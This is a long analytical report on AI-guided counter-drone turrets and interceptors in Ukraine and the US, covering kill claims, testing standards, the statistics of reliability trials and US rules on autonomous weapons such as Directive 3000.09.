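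The maker sells Bullfrog as a counter-drone weapon, but its own footage shows the gun switching from targets in the air to targets on the ground. TechSpot saw no software safeguard that would stop the system from identifying people as targets. The footage is evidence of the tracking software's capabilities, but it doesn't show which targets the Marines will allow, and a promotional film may omit an existing restriction. The capability is plausible because software that can follow a small drone against a cluttered background should be able to follow a walking person. Whether a weapon can select people as well as objects matters a great deal in the legal debate.

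Limiting how low the gun can aim could protect people on the ground, but small attack drones often fly just above the ground and could stay below that limit. A vehicle also moves among friendly troops, so a firing sector that is safe at one stop may contain another unit at the next. The Kyiv turrets stay in one place while in use, so their crews can work out the safe sectors once.

| | Turrets in Kyiv | Bullfrog for L-MADIS |
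|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | More than 12 in use, eight more planned | Prototype contract |
| Who approves firing | Accounts conflict | An operator, for each shot |
| Able to fire without approval | Yes, according to its developers in 2025 | No, according to TechSpot |
| Limits on firing sectors | No details public | TechSpot mentions none |
| Protection of friendly aircraft | No details public | TechSpot mentions none |
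| Hit rate | Not public | TechSpot gives none |

### How many drones have the turrets shot down?

The best official figures are vague. On 29 October Ukraine's defence ministry said automated turrets had destroyed more than 60 targets in its private air-defence project and "dozens" of drones over Kyiv in the previous month, according to *Приватна ППО знищила вже понад 60 цілей за допомогою автоматизованих турелей* (2026) from the state news agency Укрінформ. The project lets companies form armed teams to protect their own plants and power facilities. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Brave1* (2026) reports that almost 100 companies had joined by mid-October.

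The figure of 60 is open to doubt because, as Vivdych (2026) points out in *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv*, the ministry had given the same figure two weeks earlier for all private teams. The headline on that earlier announcement (Бережная, 2026, *Частная ПВО в Украине*) mentions drones as well as turrets among the teams' weapons. If the teams' drones shot anything down, the ministry seems to have credited the turrets with other weapons' kills.

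Neither count can be converted into a hit rate, because the ministry has not published the number of engagements. The closest available figure is from August, when Ракурс's *Частная ПВО уже сбила более 50 воздушных целей* reported that private teams had gone on duty almost 400 times and shot down more than 50 targets, or about one for every eight turns of duty. The teams' hit rate could still be high, because on many of those turns no drone may have come within range.

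The turrets' share of the national total is small. The ministry lists 7,143 Shahed-family drones and decoys for October, including 2,688 jet-powered ones. Even 99 kills, the most that "dozens" can reasonably mean, would be 1.4% of that. The ministry's total is doubtful, because the Air Force data cited earlier show only 6,158 drones launched that month, decoys included. Two units may have claimed the same drone, which could also affect the turrets' count, since several weapons often fire at a drone over Kyiv. For example, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine deploys newest automated remote-controlled turrets in Kyiv Oblast* reports that a Kyiv region official credited turrets and other air defences together with kills during a June raid of 656 drones.

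The developers claim more than officials do. They say Sky Sentinel can hit targets flying at up to 800 kilometres an hour, and LB.ua (2026) repeats a claim that it destroyed targets a fifth the size of a Shahed in field trials. Militarnyi's *Sky Sentinel* reports that an early prototype shot down four Shaheds at the front. The reported Geran-5 kills give some support to the speed claim. According to Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones*, Ihnat doubted that the turrets could hit jet drones until he saw the results. The developers have offered no published test to support their claim that the turret can tell a bird from a Shahed.

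Ihnat also said that artificial intelligence had "eliminated human error". It may well have eliminated most of a gunner's aiming errors, but the software could still aim accurately at the wrong aircraft. The official statements give no figure for how often it picks the wrong object.

No independent test of Sky Sentinel appears to be public. Serowik's paper analyses the system, but its summary reports no trials. The chief executive of the American company 9 Mothers, one of the two companies behind a turret called Edda, said it had completed "a large number" of tests but would not give details, according to Shephard's *US military tests AI-powered CUAS turret against drone swarms*.

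### Ammunition, missed bullets and debris

Makers prefer to publish the cost of a kill. Edda's suppliers quote a price starting at $7 per target, and Bullfrog's maker says a kill can cost as little as $10. Both figures are best cases, and neither company has explained how it calculated them. If a bullet costs about a dollar, $10 buys what Bullfrog can fire in about 0.7 seconds, or ten bullets. An average kill probably takes more. But even 200 bullets would cost only $200, far less than a missile, so the economic case for guns does not depend on the makers' figures. A Sky Sentinel costs $150,000, about as much as one of the jet drones it is meant to stop, which Ukrainian experts price at $100,000 to $200,000.

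The number of bullets matters more for safety, because every bullet that misses comes down somewhere. Ukraine has not published how many rounds the Kyiv turrets have fired, or how many people or buildings have been hit by falling bullets or wreckage. Officials have warned residents to stay behind interior walls while the turrets fire. Khrapchynskyi says this is normal advice for any air raid, because a damaged drone's warhead can explode at window height as it falls, but his explanation does not address the danger from falling bullets.

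Turrets stand close to the sites they protect, so the wreckage of their targets is likely to land in the city. If a turret stops a jet drone flying at 400 kilometres an hour at a height of 200 metres, the wreckage takes more than 6 seconds to fall and could travel about 700 metres in that time, or less with air resistance. A drone hit half a kilometre from a power station may therefore still strike it. It is safer to shoot the drone down over farmland if a longer-range weapon can do so. If only the turret is left, firing at an armed drone will usually be right, because the drone would otherwise probably hit its target directly.

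The short range also limits what a dozen turrets can protect. If each covers a radius of 1 kilometre, 12 turrets cover about 38 square kilometres, or less than 5% of Kyiv. The developers estimate that a city needs 10 to 30 turrets. Thirty such turrets would cover about 11% of Kyiv, and even with a radius of 2 kilometres they would cover less than half, so the estimate makes sense only for guarding particular sites.

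### Does human approval take too long?

The case for letting turrets fire automatically appears strong. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026) gives the speed of jet drones as about 400 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a drone 1 kilometre away hits its target in 9 seconds, so hesitating for 10 seconds can mean losing a power station. Russia launched 63,000 attack drones in the first nine months of 2026, about 230 a day, and crews get tired after night upon night of alerts. Automatic fire also has a long history, as the US Navy's Phalanx gun, in production since 1978, can detect, evaluate and engage targets automatically.

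But the argument depends on the person deciding within those 9 seconds. The table tests this for a hypothetical turret that can hit drones within 1 kilometre, with a drone flying straight at it at 400 kilometres an hour. As in the earlier calculation, building a track takes 3 seconds and the person's decision takes 6.

| Distance at first detection | Time left to aim and fire, with human approval | Time left to aim and fire, without it |
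|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 9 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1.5 km | 4.5 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1 km | None | 6 seconds |

When the system detects a drone at 10 kilometres, waiting for human approval doesn't delay firing, because once the system has built a track the person has 78 seconds to decide before the drone comes within range. When it detects the drone at 1 kilometre, the same decision takes all the time available to engage it. The value of automatic fire therefore depends mainly on how late the system first detects the drone, and a better radar or a link to a distant one can remove most of that value.

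Kyiv should usually get early warning. The city is roughly 90 kilometres from the nearest border, more than 13 minutes' flight at this speed, and the air-defence network tracks drones across the country. Some drones will still disappear behind buildings or fly too low for the radar, and the bottom row applies to those. The drone may also slow down at the end of its flight. Khrapchynskyi describes one that slowed during an attempted strike on a Kyiv bridge, which would have given the defenders more time than at top speed.

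Small fibre-optic drones are slower. For the one in the earlier example, detected 25 seconds away, approval would cut the time to aim and fire from 22 seconds to 16, which is probably still enough for a turret facing a single drone.

The available evidence suggests that aiming is the step where people are too slow. ITC.ua argues for automation on the grounds that even the best operator cannot react fast enough to hit a small target in a dark sky. Ihnat praises the machine's aim. The front-line turret that Militarnyi describes, which more than ten units use, aims automatically but leaves a person to press the fire button. This evidence does not show that firing without human approval would bring down more drones. No one has published a comparison of kills with and without approval, which would settle the question.

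Large numbers of attackers strengthen the case for automatic fire, though less than they seem to. A turret has one gun, so if it needs 5 seconds for each drone and two arrive together, it will struggle with the second however quickly someone approves the shots. A person could approve both from the radar picture in 12 seconds, long before the drones came into range. The person becomes the bottleneck when one operator is responsible for many turrets. With 12 turrets and two drones approaching each, the operator would need 144 seconds to make 24 decisions at 6 seconds each, and only 78 seconds are available. A second operator would solve the problem, so the case for automatic fire depends partly on the cost of staff. The problem may also arise less often with jet drones in Ukraine, because the ministry says Russia sends them to different regions in small groups.

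An operator could instead check that a sector contains no friendly aircraft, then approve the turret to fire by itself there for a few minutes. This saves time when many drones arrive together, but its safety depends on that check, and mass raids are when the most friendly fighters and interceptor drones are in the air.

Operator fatigue is a good reason to automate the watch for drones, as the attack on Tower 22 suggests, but a weaker reason to let the turret fire unless someone objects. A tired operator is no better at stopping a mistaken shot than at approving a correct one, and the loss of the Tornado in 2003 showed that even an alert crew can miss a software error.

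### Interceptor drones that steer themselves

Interceptor drones divide the work in a similar way. In a combat test in the Kharkiv region, described in Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*, an operator picked a Shahed on a screen with one click. The interceptor flew toward it, and AI recognised and followed it in the last phase. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said the system automated 95% of the process. That figure is a poor measure of safety. The operator still chooses the target, but an interceptor that confuses it with another aircraft in the last phase can destroy a friendly drone that nobody selected.

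Such software is attractive because skilled pilots are scarce and their skill is hard to teach to thousands of recruits. The Kyiv Independent profiled a 21-year-old with the call sign Ottoman, who had shot down about 60 Shahed-type drones and explained it by saying "I just feel it".

How well the software works is much less clear. Marc Lange, who writes about military technology as techwars (2026), says that most demonstrations of interceptor drones bring down few or no target drones, because the sensors and software are hard to train and prone to error. Lange gives no data and tests such systems critically for a living, so his claim needs independent support. It is consistent with one fact he mentions, that Ukraine still employs thousands of interceptor pilots and crews.

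Ukraine's defence minister said that interceptor systems shot down more than 33,000 drones in March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine says it shot down 33,000 Russian drones in March* (2026). That is several times the number of Shaheds and decoys that Russia launches in a month, so most must have been smaller drones near the front. The figure also doesn't separate kills by interceptors that steered themselves from kills by those that a pilot flew. In October the new minister, Yevhenii Khmara, reported that interceptor drones had also succeeded against jet-powered drones (Трохимчук, *Україна вже має успішні результати застосування дронів-перехоплювачів проти реактивних БпЛА*). For both these interceptors and the turrets, the number of failed attempts would be more informative than another count of kills.

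## The European standard test for drone detection

Field trials can record misses, which Ukraine's kill counts leave out, because the testers know how many drones they flew. The EU-funded COURAGEOUS project, which began in 2021, wrote a common method for testing how well systems detect, track and identify drones. The European standards bodies, CEN-CENELEC (2024), report that the project's workshop began on 4 August 2023 and agreed on a final draft the following July. They published it in October 2024 as CEN Workshop Agreement 18150, *Unmanned aircraft systems* (CEN, 2024). The agreement is a pre-standard, because CEN states on the cover that it can "in no way be held as being an official standard".

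### Why buyers could not compare suppliers' figures

Mohamoud, van de Pol and colleagues (2024), in *An Objective-Driven Test Method for Comparative Performance Evaluation of Commercial DTI Solutions*, report that suppliers had no evidence for their performance claims and buyers had no standard test for checking them. Even truthful figures could mislead, because a supplier could advertise a much longer range by testing with a bigger drone. By the radar equation, a drone with ten times the radar cross-section can be detected 78% farther away.

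The test site also affected the results. Insurance Journal (2018) describes an FAA letter about earlier tests at airports, where crowded radio frequencies made drones' control signals harder to detect than expected. Some systems lost a drone when it stopped moving, and false alarms were so common that monitoring the systems took many people.

Police forces and other agencies ran their own trials, but these were expensive and the results did not transfer easily to other sites, according to *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025), the project's overview of its method. INTERPOL (2022) found that many countries used similar test methods but rarely discussed them with one another.

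### Scenarios and scores

The COURAGEOUS researchers reviewed more than 200 drone incidents in Europe, questioned police forces and revised their scenarios with experts. The ten final scenarios are set at a prison, an airport, a nuclear plant, a government building, a stadium, an outdoor concert, a political rally, an international summit, a land border and a maritime border. Each specifies the area to protect, the expected drones and their behaviour, the surroundings and weather, and requirements such as the distance at which the system must raise an alarm. Users can add scenarios, and armed forces would have to, because none of the ten is set on a battlefield.

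Testers compare the system's output with the drone's true path and do not need to know how the software works. Suppose a drone spends 100 seconds in the protected area. The system detects it after 10 seconds, tracks it from 15 to 55 seconds, loses it, and then tracks it as a new object from 65 to 95 seconds. The detection delay is 10 seconds. Track completeness, the share of the time in which the drone has at least one track, is 70%. Track continuity, the number of separate tracks, is 2, and the longest track covers 40% of the time. Other metrics measure errors in position and speed and count the tracks that match no real object.

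Testers then convert the results to scores between 0 and 1 and combine them, using weights that reflect the buyer's priorities. The combined score is useful to a police force choosing a detector, but in a weapon a high score for one function could hide a dangerous weakness in another. With equal weights, a system that scores 1 for detection, 1 for tracking and 0.4 for identification gets 0.8 overall, the same as a system that scores 0.8 for all three.

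The method defines the false-alarm rate as the share of alarms that are wrong, so the result depends on how many drones the testers fly. The classifier in the earlier base-rate example would have a false-alarm rate of 0.4% during the mass attack and 81% on the quiet day. A trial with many drones and few other objects would therefore produce a misleadingly low rate.

The researchers also measure false positives by their duration. If a system labels a bird as a drone for two seconds during a ten-minute flight, the score hardly changes, but an automatic weapon could fire in those two seconds.

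### The COURAGEOUS field trials

The team first tested its scoring software on a simple simulated detector with known characteristics, then held field trials in Greece, Belgium and Spain. *COURAGEOUS test methods for counter UAS systems* describes one of these trials, based on the maritime-border scenario. Off-the-shelf and home-built drones carried GPS loggers to record their true paths. They flew planned routes at different heights and speeds, and police units added free flights to simulate more erratic movement. Suppliers recorded their systems' output in a common data format so that the team could match each track to a real drone.

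Mohamoud and colleagues processed output from more than 20 systems but published no performance results, because their agreement with the participating companies keeps the data confidential. The project's overview also omits the results, citing the sensitivity of data about tools that protect critical infrastructure. The public evidence therefore shows that the method can score real systems, but not what share of drones even the best system missed.

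### INTERPOL's results from Oslo

INTERPOL published far more from its exercise at Oslo's Gardermoen airport on 28–30 September 2021. Seventeen systems took part in 61 tests over 52 flights while the airport stayed open. The organisers gave the systems code names but published their scores and detection times.

The four systems in the radar test took between 17 and 106 seconds to detect the drone. Timing began at the start of the test, not when the drone came into range, so these figures do not show how much warning an airport would get. Results also varied widely between flights. Njord, a system that combined radio, camera and radar, took 45 and 39 seconds on two flights but 273 on another. In a separate test of nine jammers, seven made the pilot lose control of the drone, at distances of 300 to 1,000 metres. One failed, and the organisers disqualified another for jamming GPS.

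Some of the published averages are misleading. Brage's average of 399 points, the highest of the multi-sensor systems, omits a third flight, for which the results show no detection and a score of 0. Including it would lower the average to 266 and move Brage from first place to third. INTERPOL's summary also understates radar's average, because INTERPOL divided the radar total by 15 flights when only 11 had scores. Dividing by 11 raises the average from 223 points to 304 and moves radar from last place to first, ahead of passive sensors at 253 and multi-sensor systems at 249.

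Even with this correction, the averages do not show that radar is best. The radars were tested only against the largest drone, which weighed 3.8 kilograms, while the passive sensors were also tested against one weighing 249 grams. The scoring was also far too lenient about false alarms for a weapon. A system earned 50 points for detecting the drone and lost 3 for each false positive, so it could produce 16 false positives and still gain from the detection.

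### The American tests

The FAA flew far more test flights, 14,772 at five airports, using 42 drones to test 30 technologies, according to Lyons and Patterson's *Section 383 Update and UAS Detection System Process* (2024). GAO's *Federal Efforts to Address Unauthorized Drone Flights Near Airports* (2024) explains that the FAA first checked in Atlantic City that each technology was safe for further testing, then moved on to the other four airports.

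The FAA's reported "success rates" of 62% for detection technologies and 33% for technologies that stop drones are the shares that completed the programme, so a detector could count as a success and still miss many drones. Defense Daily's *FAA Drone Detection And Mitigation Testing Shows Mixed Results* noted that the FAA was still analysing how well the systems had performed. In March 2026 the agency told GAO, Congress's auditor, that research on the effects of such systems was still under way.

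Testing has continued away from airports. In 2025 the FAA ran tests in Alaska and New Jersey and chose a site in New Mexico for its hot, dry climate. FAA (2025) announced that the New Jersey tests, on 14–25 April, would use more than 100 off-the-shelf drones. Chen's *TSA cUAS Testing Support* reports that FAA staff observed tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida on 13–17 July 2026, led by the Transportation Security Administration, which is responsible for airport security. Chen's *Risk Appetite and RF Threshold Associated with C-UAS in an Airport Environment* reports that the two agencies assessed systems together near the base the following week.

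### How many trials a reliability claim needs

Suppose a system makes an error in a share p of independent trials. The chance of getting through n trials without an error is

(1 − p)^n

If a system makes no errors in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is the rate at which that result would have a 5% chance. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 trials without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below one in 1,000. A system with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of completing that many trials without an error.

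The table shows what trials of different sizes could establish if none of them produced an error.

| Trials without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 3 (a typical number of flights per system in each Oslo detection test) | 63% |
| 61 (all the Oslo tests together) | 4.8% |
| 492 (the FAA's flights divided equally among 30 technologies) | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The equal division is only illustrative, since several technologies may have observed the same flight. At Oslo's pace of 52 flights in three days, 3,000 flights would take nearly six months. If the system makes a single error, the upper bound on its error rate is about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 4,700 trials rather than 3,000 to bring the bound down to 0.1%.

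Testers fly drones to measure how often the system misses attackers. To measure false engagements, they can leave it running with its weapon disconnected and record its decisions about the harmless objects that pass. On the quiet day in the earlier example, 995 harmless objects pass the base, so collecting 3,000 would take about three days. But a system that fired at one in 1,000 would fire wrongly about once a day. To be 95% confident that it would average less than one wrong shot a year, testers would have to run it for about three years without a wrong decision to fire.

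### When a clean record misleads

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but flights on the same day share the same weather, background and sensor settings. If testers make 30 flights on each of 100 days, and results from the same day have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 flights are equivalent to only about 3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.5), or 194, independent flights. The upper bound then rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. The FAA's flights used only five flight patterns, so many must have resembled one another. Adding sites, seasons and drone types would provide more information than repeating the same flight. The *UAS Detection Mitigation Systems ARC Final Report* (2024), from an FAA advisory committee, also recommends testing in varied environments.

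A clean record also applies to only one version of the software. Radio detectors need frequent updates to their libraries of known drones, and INTERPOL recommends testing systems regularly as drones and the surroundings change. A supplier that updated its software every month would have to make 100 flights a day to complete 3,000 for each version. A cheaper check is to run the old and new versions on the same recordings and examine every track on which they disagree. This can find new errors only in situations that the recordings contain.

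A supplier can also pass the 3,000-trial test by luck if it tries often enough. A system with an error rate of one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing the test without an error. If the supplier keeps making changes that do not improve the system and retesting it, the chance of at least one pass is more than 50% after 14 attempts. A buyer who sees only the successful test would be too confident in the system, so suppliers should have to disclose the failures as well.

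Finally, the upper bound applies to the mix of conditions that the testers chose, while an opponent looks for those in which the system performs worst. A radio detector could detect every radio-controlled drone in 3,000 trials and still miss every drone steered through an optical fibre. In the COURAGEOUS project's survey of 144 systems, 53% relied on one detection technology, usually radio monitoring or radar, so they had no second kind of sensor to detect what the first missed.

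### What a test of automatic fire would have to add

The European method stops at identification and does not test the decision to engage. The project's overview calls this restriction "highly artificial" and recommends that future work link detection to interception.

A test of automatic fire could keep the weapon disconnected and record when the software would have fired, at what, and where a missed shot would have landed. It should have separate pass marks for missed attackers and false engagements, so that a system must pass both. It should also recreate the situations behind earlier accidents, including a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, a friendly drone missing from the flight list and a drifting balloon.

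The test also needs a trial in which a hostile drone crosses paths with a friendly one. If the software swaps their tracks, an approved shot could be sent at the friendly drone, whereas a track that breaks and restarts may only cause a delay. The existing continuity metric is not enough to score this trial, because it counts the tracks each drone has had and is 2 in both cases.

Mohamoud and colleagues' metrics do not measure resistance to adversarial inputs. A better test would include a team of adaptive attackers, who could use decoys as well as altered signals. The free flights by police units were a small step in this direction. cUAS Hub's *DHS Details Results of Counter UAS Testing in North Dakota* reports that the U.S. Department of Homeland Security is also planning exercises with such teams. Testers should report how much knowledge and effort the attackers needed to beat the system.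 An average error rate would mean little, because the attackers would repeat whatever worked.

Human supervisors need a separate test. In Oslo, the suppliers' trained staff operated the systems, whereas INTERPOL expects the usual operator to be a police officer or someone responsible for the site. Testers could put such people on normal shifts, occasionally make the system select a wrong target, and count how often the operators stop the shot in time. To show that they stop at least 90% of wrong shots, they would have to stop about 30 in a row. The planted errors would have to be rare, because frequent ones would keep the operators unusually alert. At one error per shift, the test would take about 30 shifts.

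### Can simulation and recorded data fill the gap?

Simulation could provide many of these trials without the cost of flying them. A computer can simulate thousands of attacks overnight, including some too dangerous to stage, such as a hostile drone flying close to an airliner. Recorded data contain real birds, weather and radio interference, and testers can replay them after every software update. Both are good ways to find faults, and one realistic failure can be enough to reject a system.

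Simulations and recordings provide weaker evidence that a system is safe. A simulator reproduces only the problems its designers thought to include, so a million clean runs would not reveal an unknown kind of reflection that confuses the real radar. The COURAGEOUS team used what it called a "basic low fidelity model" to check its scoring method, not to estimate the reliability of a real product. Recordings cannot respond to the software. If a new version of the software would have turned the camera toward another object, the recording may contain no image of that object. A recorded attacker also cannot change tactics. Developers who reuse the same recordings can end up tuning their software to them.

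Testers can check a simulator by comparing its predictions with real flights, but this also takes many trials. If the simulator correctly predicted the outcome of 300 independent flights, it could still be wrong in up to 1% of cases, ten times a claimed error rate of one in 1,000.

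## Rules on firing without a human decision

Directive 3000.09, the American military's main policy on autonomous weapons, sets no maximum error rate, so a supplier could not gain permission for its weapon to fire by itself just by proving a rate below one in 1,000. The directive regulates what operators must be able to do, what the weapon may aim at and which officials must approve it. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the directive does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, although news reports often suggest it does.

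### How the directive classifies weapons

The directive classifies a weapon by what its operator does, not by how advanced its software is.

| Category in the directive | What the weapon does | Closest mode of control |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected | Operator-approved |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets while an operator can watch and stop it | Operator-supervised |
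| Autonomous | Once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator | Unsupervised |

The match in the first row is only approximate, because one approval can cover a whole group. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* quotes the directive's examples, which include a particular flight of enemy aircraft, and notes that the directive doesn't specify how tightly bounded a group must be. It also raises the question of what should happen if a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. Similarly, an air defence operator might approve fire at eight approaching drones, which then separate while a friendly interceptor flies in among them. The weapon would still count as semi-autonomous, but the friendly aircraft's safety would depend on the tracking software correctly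 following the eight drones the operator had approved.

A weapon's category also depends on how its owner uses it. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. The Sky Sentinel turrets in Kyiv could likewise switch categories without a change to the gun.

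In every category, the design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The U.S. government said in a 2018 paper that no single level is appropriate for every weapon and situation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the phrase requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. A commander who checked the sector for friendly aircraft and then switched a turret to automatic fire for ten minutes could plausibly meet that standard.

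The directive explicitly allows supervised weapons to fire without a human approving each target. A Defense Department official described it incorrectly in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", though that may be true of current practice.

### The exemption for defensive systems

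The US military normally needs approval from three senior officials before it formally develops a weapon that selects its own targets, and again before it fields one. Many counter-drone weapons can be exempt from this review. The Department of Defense's original policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), exempted supervised weapons used for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack uses more attackers than the defence can handle at once. The weapon had to be defending an installation with people in it, or be aboard a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft, and it could not select people as targets.

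The 2012 text also exempted autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some forms of electronic attack. A jammer that chose which drones to jam could therefore be exempt even if nobody supervised it. Semi-autonomous weapons were exempt too, but if an uncrewed one loses its link to the operator, it must not select a target the operator had not already chosen. An interceptor drone that lost its link could continue toward the approved Shahed but could not switch to another.

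These weapons are exempt only from the senior review. They still go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process for new weapons, and the directive's testing rules still apply.

The exemption makes most sense for a base under mass attack, when nearly every alarm is correct and people may not have time to approve each shot. But a false alarm can also appear urgent. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, Patriot crews reacted to a ballistic missile that did not exist. The ban on selecting people as targets protects someone walking past a turret better than a pilot whose aircraft is misidentified. It would not have helped the F/A-18 aircrew, because the software had selected a target it classified as a missile.

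### What changed in 2023

The revised directive is 24 pages long, up from 15, and adds a flowchart for officials and a permanent working group to advise on reviews. Experts told Breaking Defense that the revision made approval easier to get, mainly because the 2012 version had not explained how to go through the process. The table compares the passages most relevant to drone defence.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
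|---|---|---|
| Where an exempt weapon may be | At the defended installation or aboard the defended platform | Also in a networked defence where the weapon is "not co-located" |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Exempt if a supervised weapon engages only objects |
| Opponents in testing | "Adaptive adversaries" | Adaptive adversaries using realistic countermeasures |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other operational constraints |
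| Waiver of senior review | Deputy Secretary, in urgent need | Deputy Secretary, in urgent need |

The networked exemption suits a city or large base where one crew supervises guns several kilometres apart. Breaking Defense reads it as allowing a weapon to keep firing after the network fails and its remote supervisor can no longer see or stop it. That reading is disputable because a weapon that nobody can stop does not meet the directive's definition of operator-supervised. The safest design would stop automatic fire when the link fails, but an enemy could then disable the gun by jamming the link. The Pentagon would have to decide whether unsupervised fire or a disabled gun is worse at each site, and the quoted wording does not settle this.

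Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, thinks the exemption for uncrewed vehicles is broader than it looks. He argues that almost any shot by a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone, and that a tank, though an object, has people inside. The objection about people inside has little force when the target is an attacking drone, but it applies fully when the software has mistaken a crewed helicopter for one.

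It is unclear how much the senior review has restrained autonomous weapons. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said the Pentagon later told campaigners that it could not comment on specific weapons. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and to tell lawmakers when it waives the review.

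### What the directive requires of testing

The rules require testers to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts, which is a harder test than the European method for drone detectors. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for instructions. The 2023 text applies the same requirement to the intended area, so a gun cleared for one sector should not follow a drone into the next.

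The controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand, show what the system is doing, and provide clear ways to turn functions on and off. These rules address some of the problems that led to the Patriot accidents, such as the confusion over automatic mode that Hawley describes in the F/A-18 shootdown.

After the first operational tests, every change to the system requires further testing. The 2012 text calls for regression tests, which repeat earlier tests on the new software to check that critical safety features still work. Testers must also look for new operating states, such as a mode the previous version could not enter, and examine how the weapon behaves in each. The Congressional Research Service says the system must also be retested if machine learning changes its operating state.

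Regression testing is well suited to checking that a "cease fire" button still works. It is less useful for evaluating a retrained classifier, which may confuse different objects than before even if the system's buttons and modes are unchanged. Finding those errors would require testing with new recordings, flights and harmless objects.

Most importantly, the directive does not define a passing test result. For weapons that need senior review, the 2012 text calls for reliability "to a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement. This flexibility is sensible, because a gun beside an airport should meet a stricter standard than one that fires over empty desert. But it means that officials could accept 30 successful trials or demand 3,000, and outsiders would not know which.

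### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new text, which leaves the 2023 version as the latest public one. By law, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, but that notice need not be public.

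Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, who wrote the CSIS paper, want the update to cover command software as well as individual weapons. In a networked air defence, one program may combine the radar tracks, choose the targets and assign each to a gun, which then engages only what it has been given. Officials who assess only the gun may miss the software that chose the target. Bondar and Mande mainly want the United States to adopt autonomy faster, but their definition would also help anyone who wants stricter testing, because it would bring more of the system under the directive.

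Some senators want to put safeguards into law. Before the September deadline, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would have required the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS. Incident reports would be especially useful for counter-drone systems if they included wrong shots that hurt nobody. The same classification error can lead a system to shoot down a balloon or an airliner, and the harmless cases should provide many more chances to learn from it.

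Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was not particularly worried about the update, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He favoured a law to keep people central to decisions on the use of force. Senator Mike Rounds thought any policy could be out of date within six months. A yearly review would help, but classifiers can change monthly, so the rule on retesting after each change probably matters more.

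### Faster approval of counter-drone weapons

While the update was pending, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials in a memorandum dated 28 September 2026 to approve counter-drone equipment more quickly. He treated delay as an operational risk, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). An official who refuses a request must document the reason and send it to Task Force 401. If an official has not acted within 30 days, the requesting unit must notify Hegseth's office.

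*Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), based on the Pentagon's announcement, describes changes to four kinds of review.

| Review | What becomes faster | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to run software on military networks | One process for the whole department, taking days or weeks instead of months | The system must already have passed testing |
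| Use of radio frequencies | The Pentagon's chief information officer will recommend ways to speed up approval | Units still need approval for the frequencies they use |
| Weapon safety | No second review for the same system, configuration and use | A new review if a material change creates a new risk |
| Legal | Generally 10 days once reviewers have the information | The legal review itself |

Officials may also give temporary or conditional approval if tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. The memorandum does not change the rules on when troops may use counter-drone weapons, so faster approval of a turret does not by itself permit it to fire without a human decision. A separate policy from December 2025 covers decisions to use these weapons inside the United States. It replaced about ten older memoranda and gave local commanders more discretion to act against drones, according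 to the Pentagon fact sheet *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*.

Counting delay as a risk is reasonable, because an enemy can attack a base while it waits for equipment. But the memorandum would probably not have helped Tower 22, whose request for an air-defence system failed because of a shortage, not slow paperwork.

Sharing test data can also save time without reducing safety. If two bases want the same gun, the second gains little from repeating a test of whether its ammunition can explode in storage. Classifiers need more testing because their accuracy depends on the site. Lenhard and colleagues' infrared detector did much worse in urban scenes than against the sky, so a reviewer who treated desert and city as the same use could approve a much less reliable weapon. Lieutenant Colonel Adam Scher, a Task Force 401 spokesman, acknowledges the general problem in *Counter-UAS task force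 turns to Intelligence Community for input* (Vincent, 2026), saying, "What works in Alaska may not work in Arizona". Reviewers should therefore count a new site as a material change for the classifier, even when the gun is identical.

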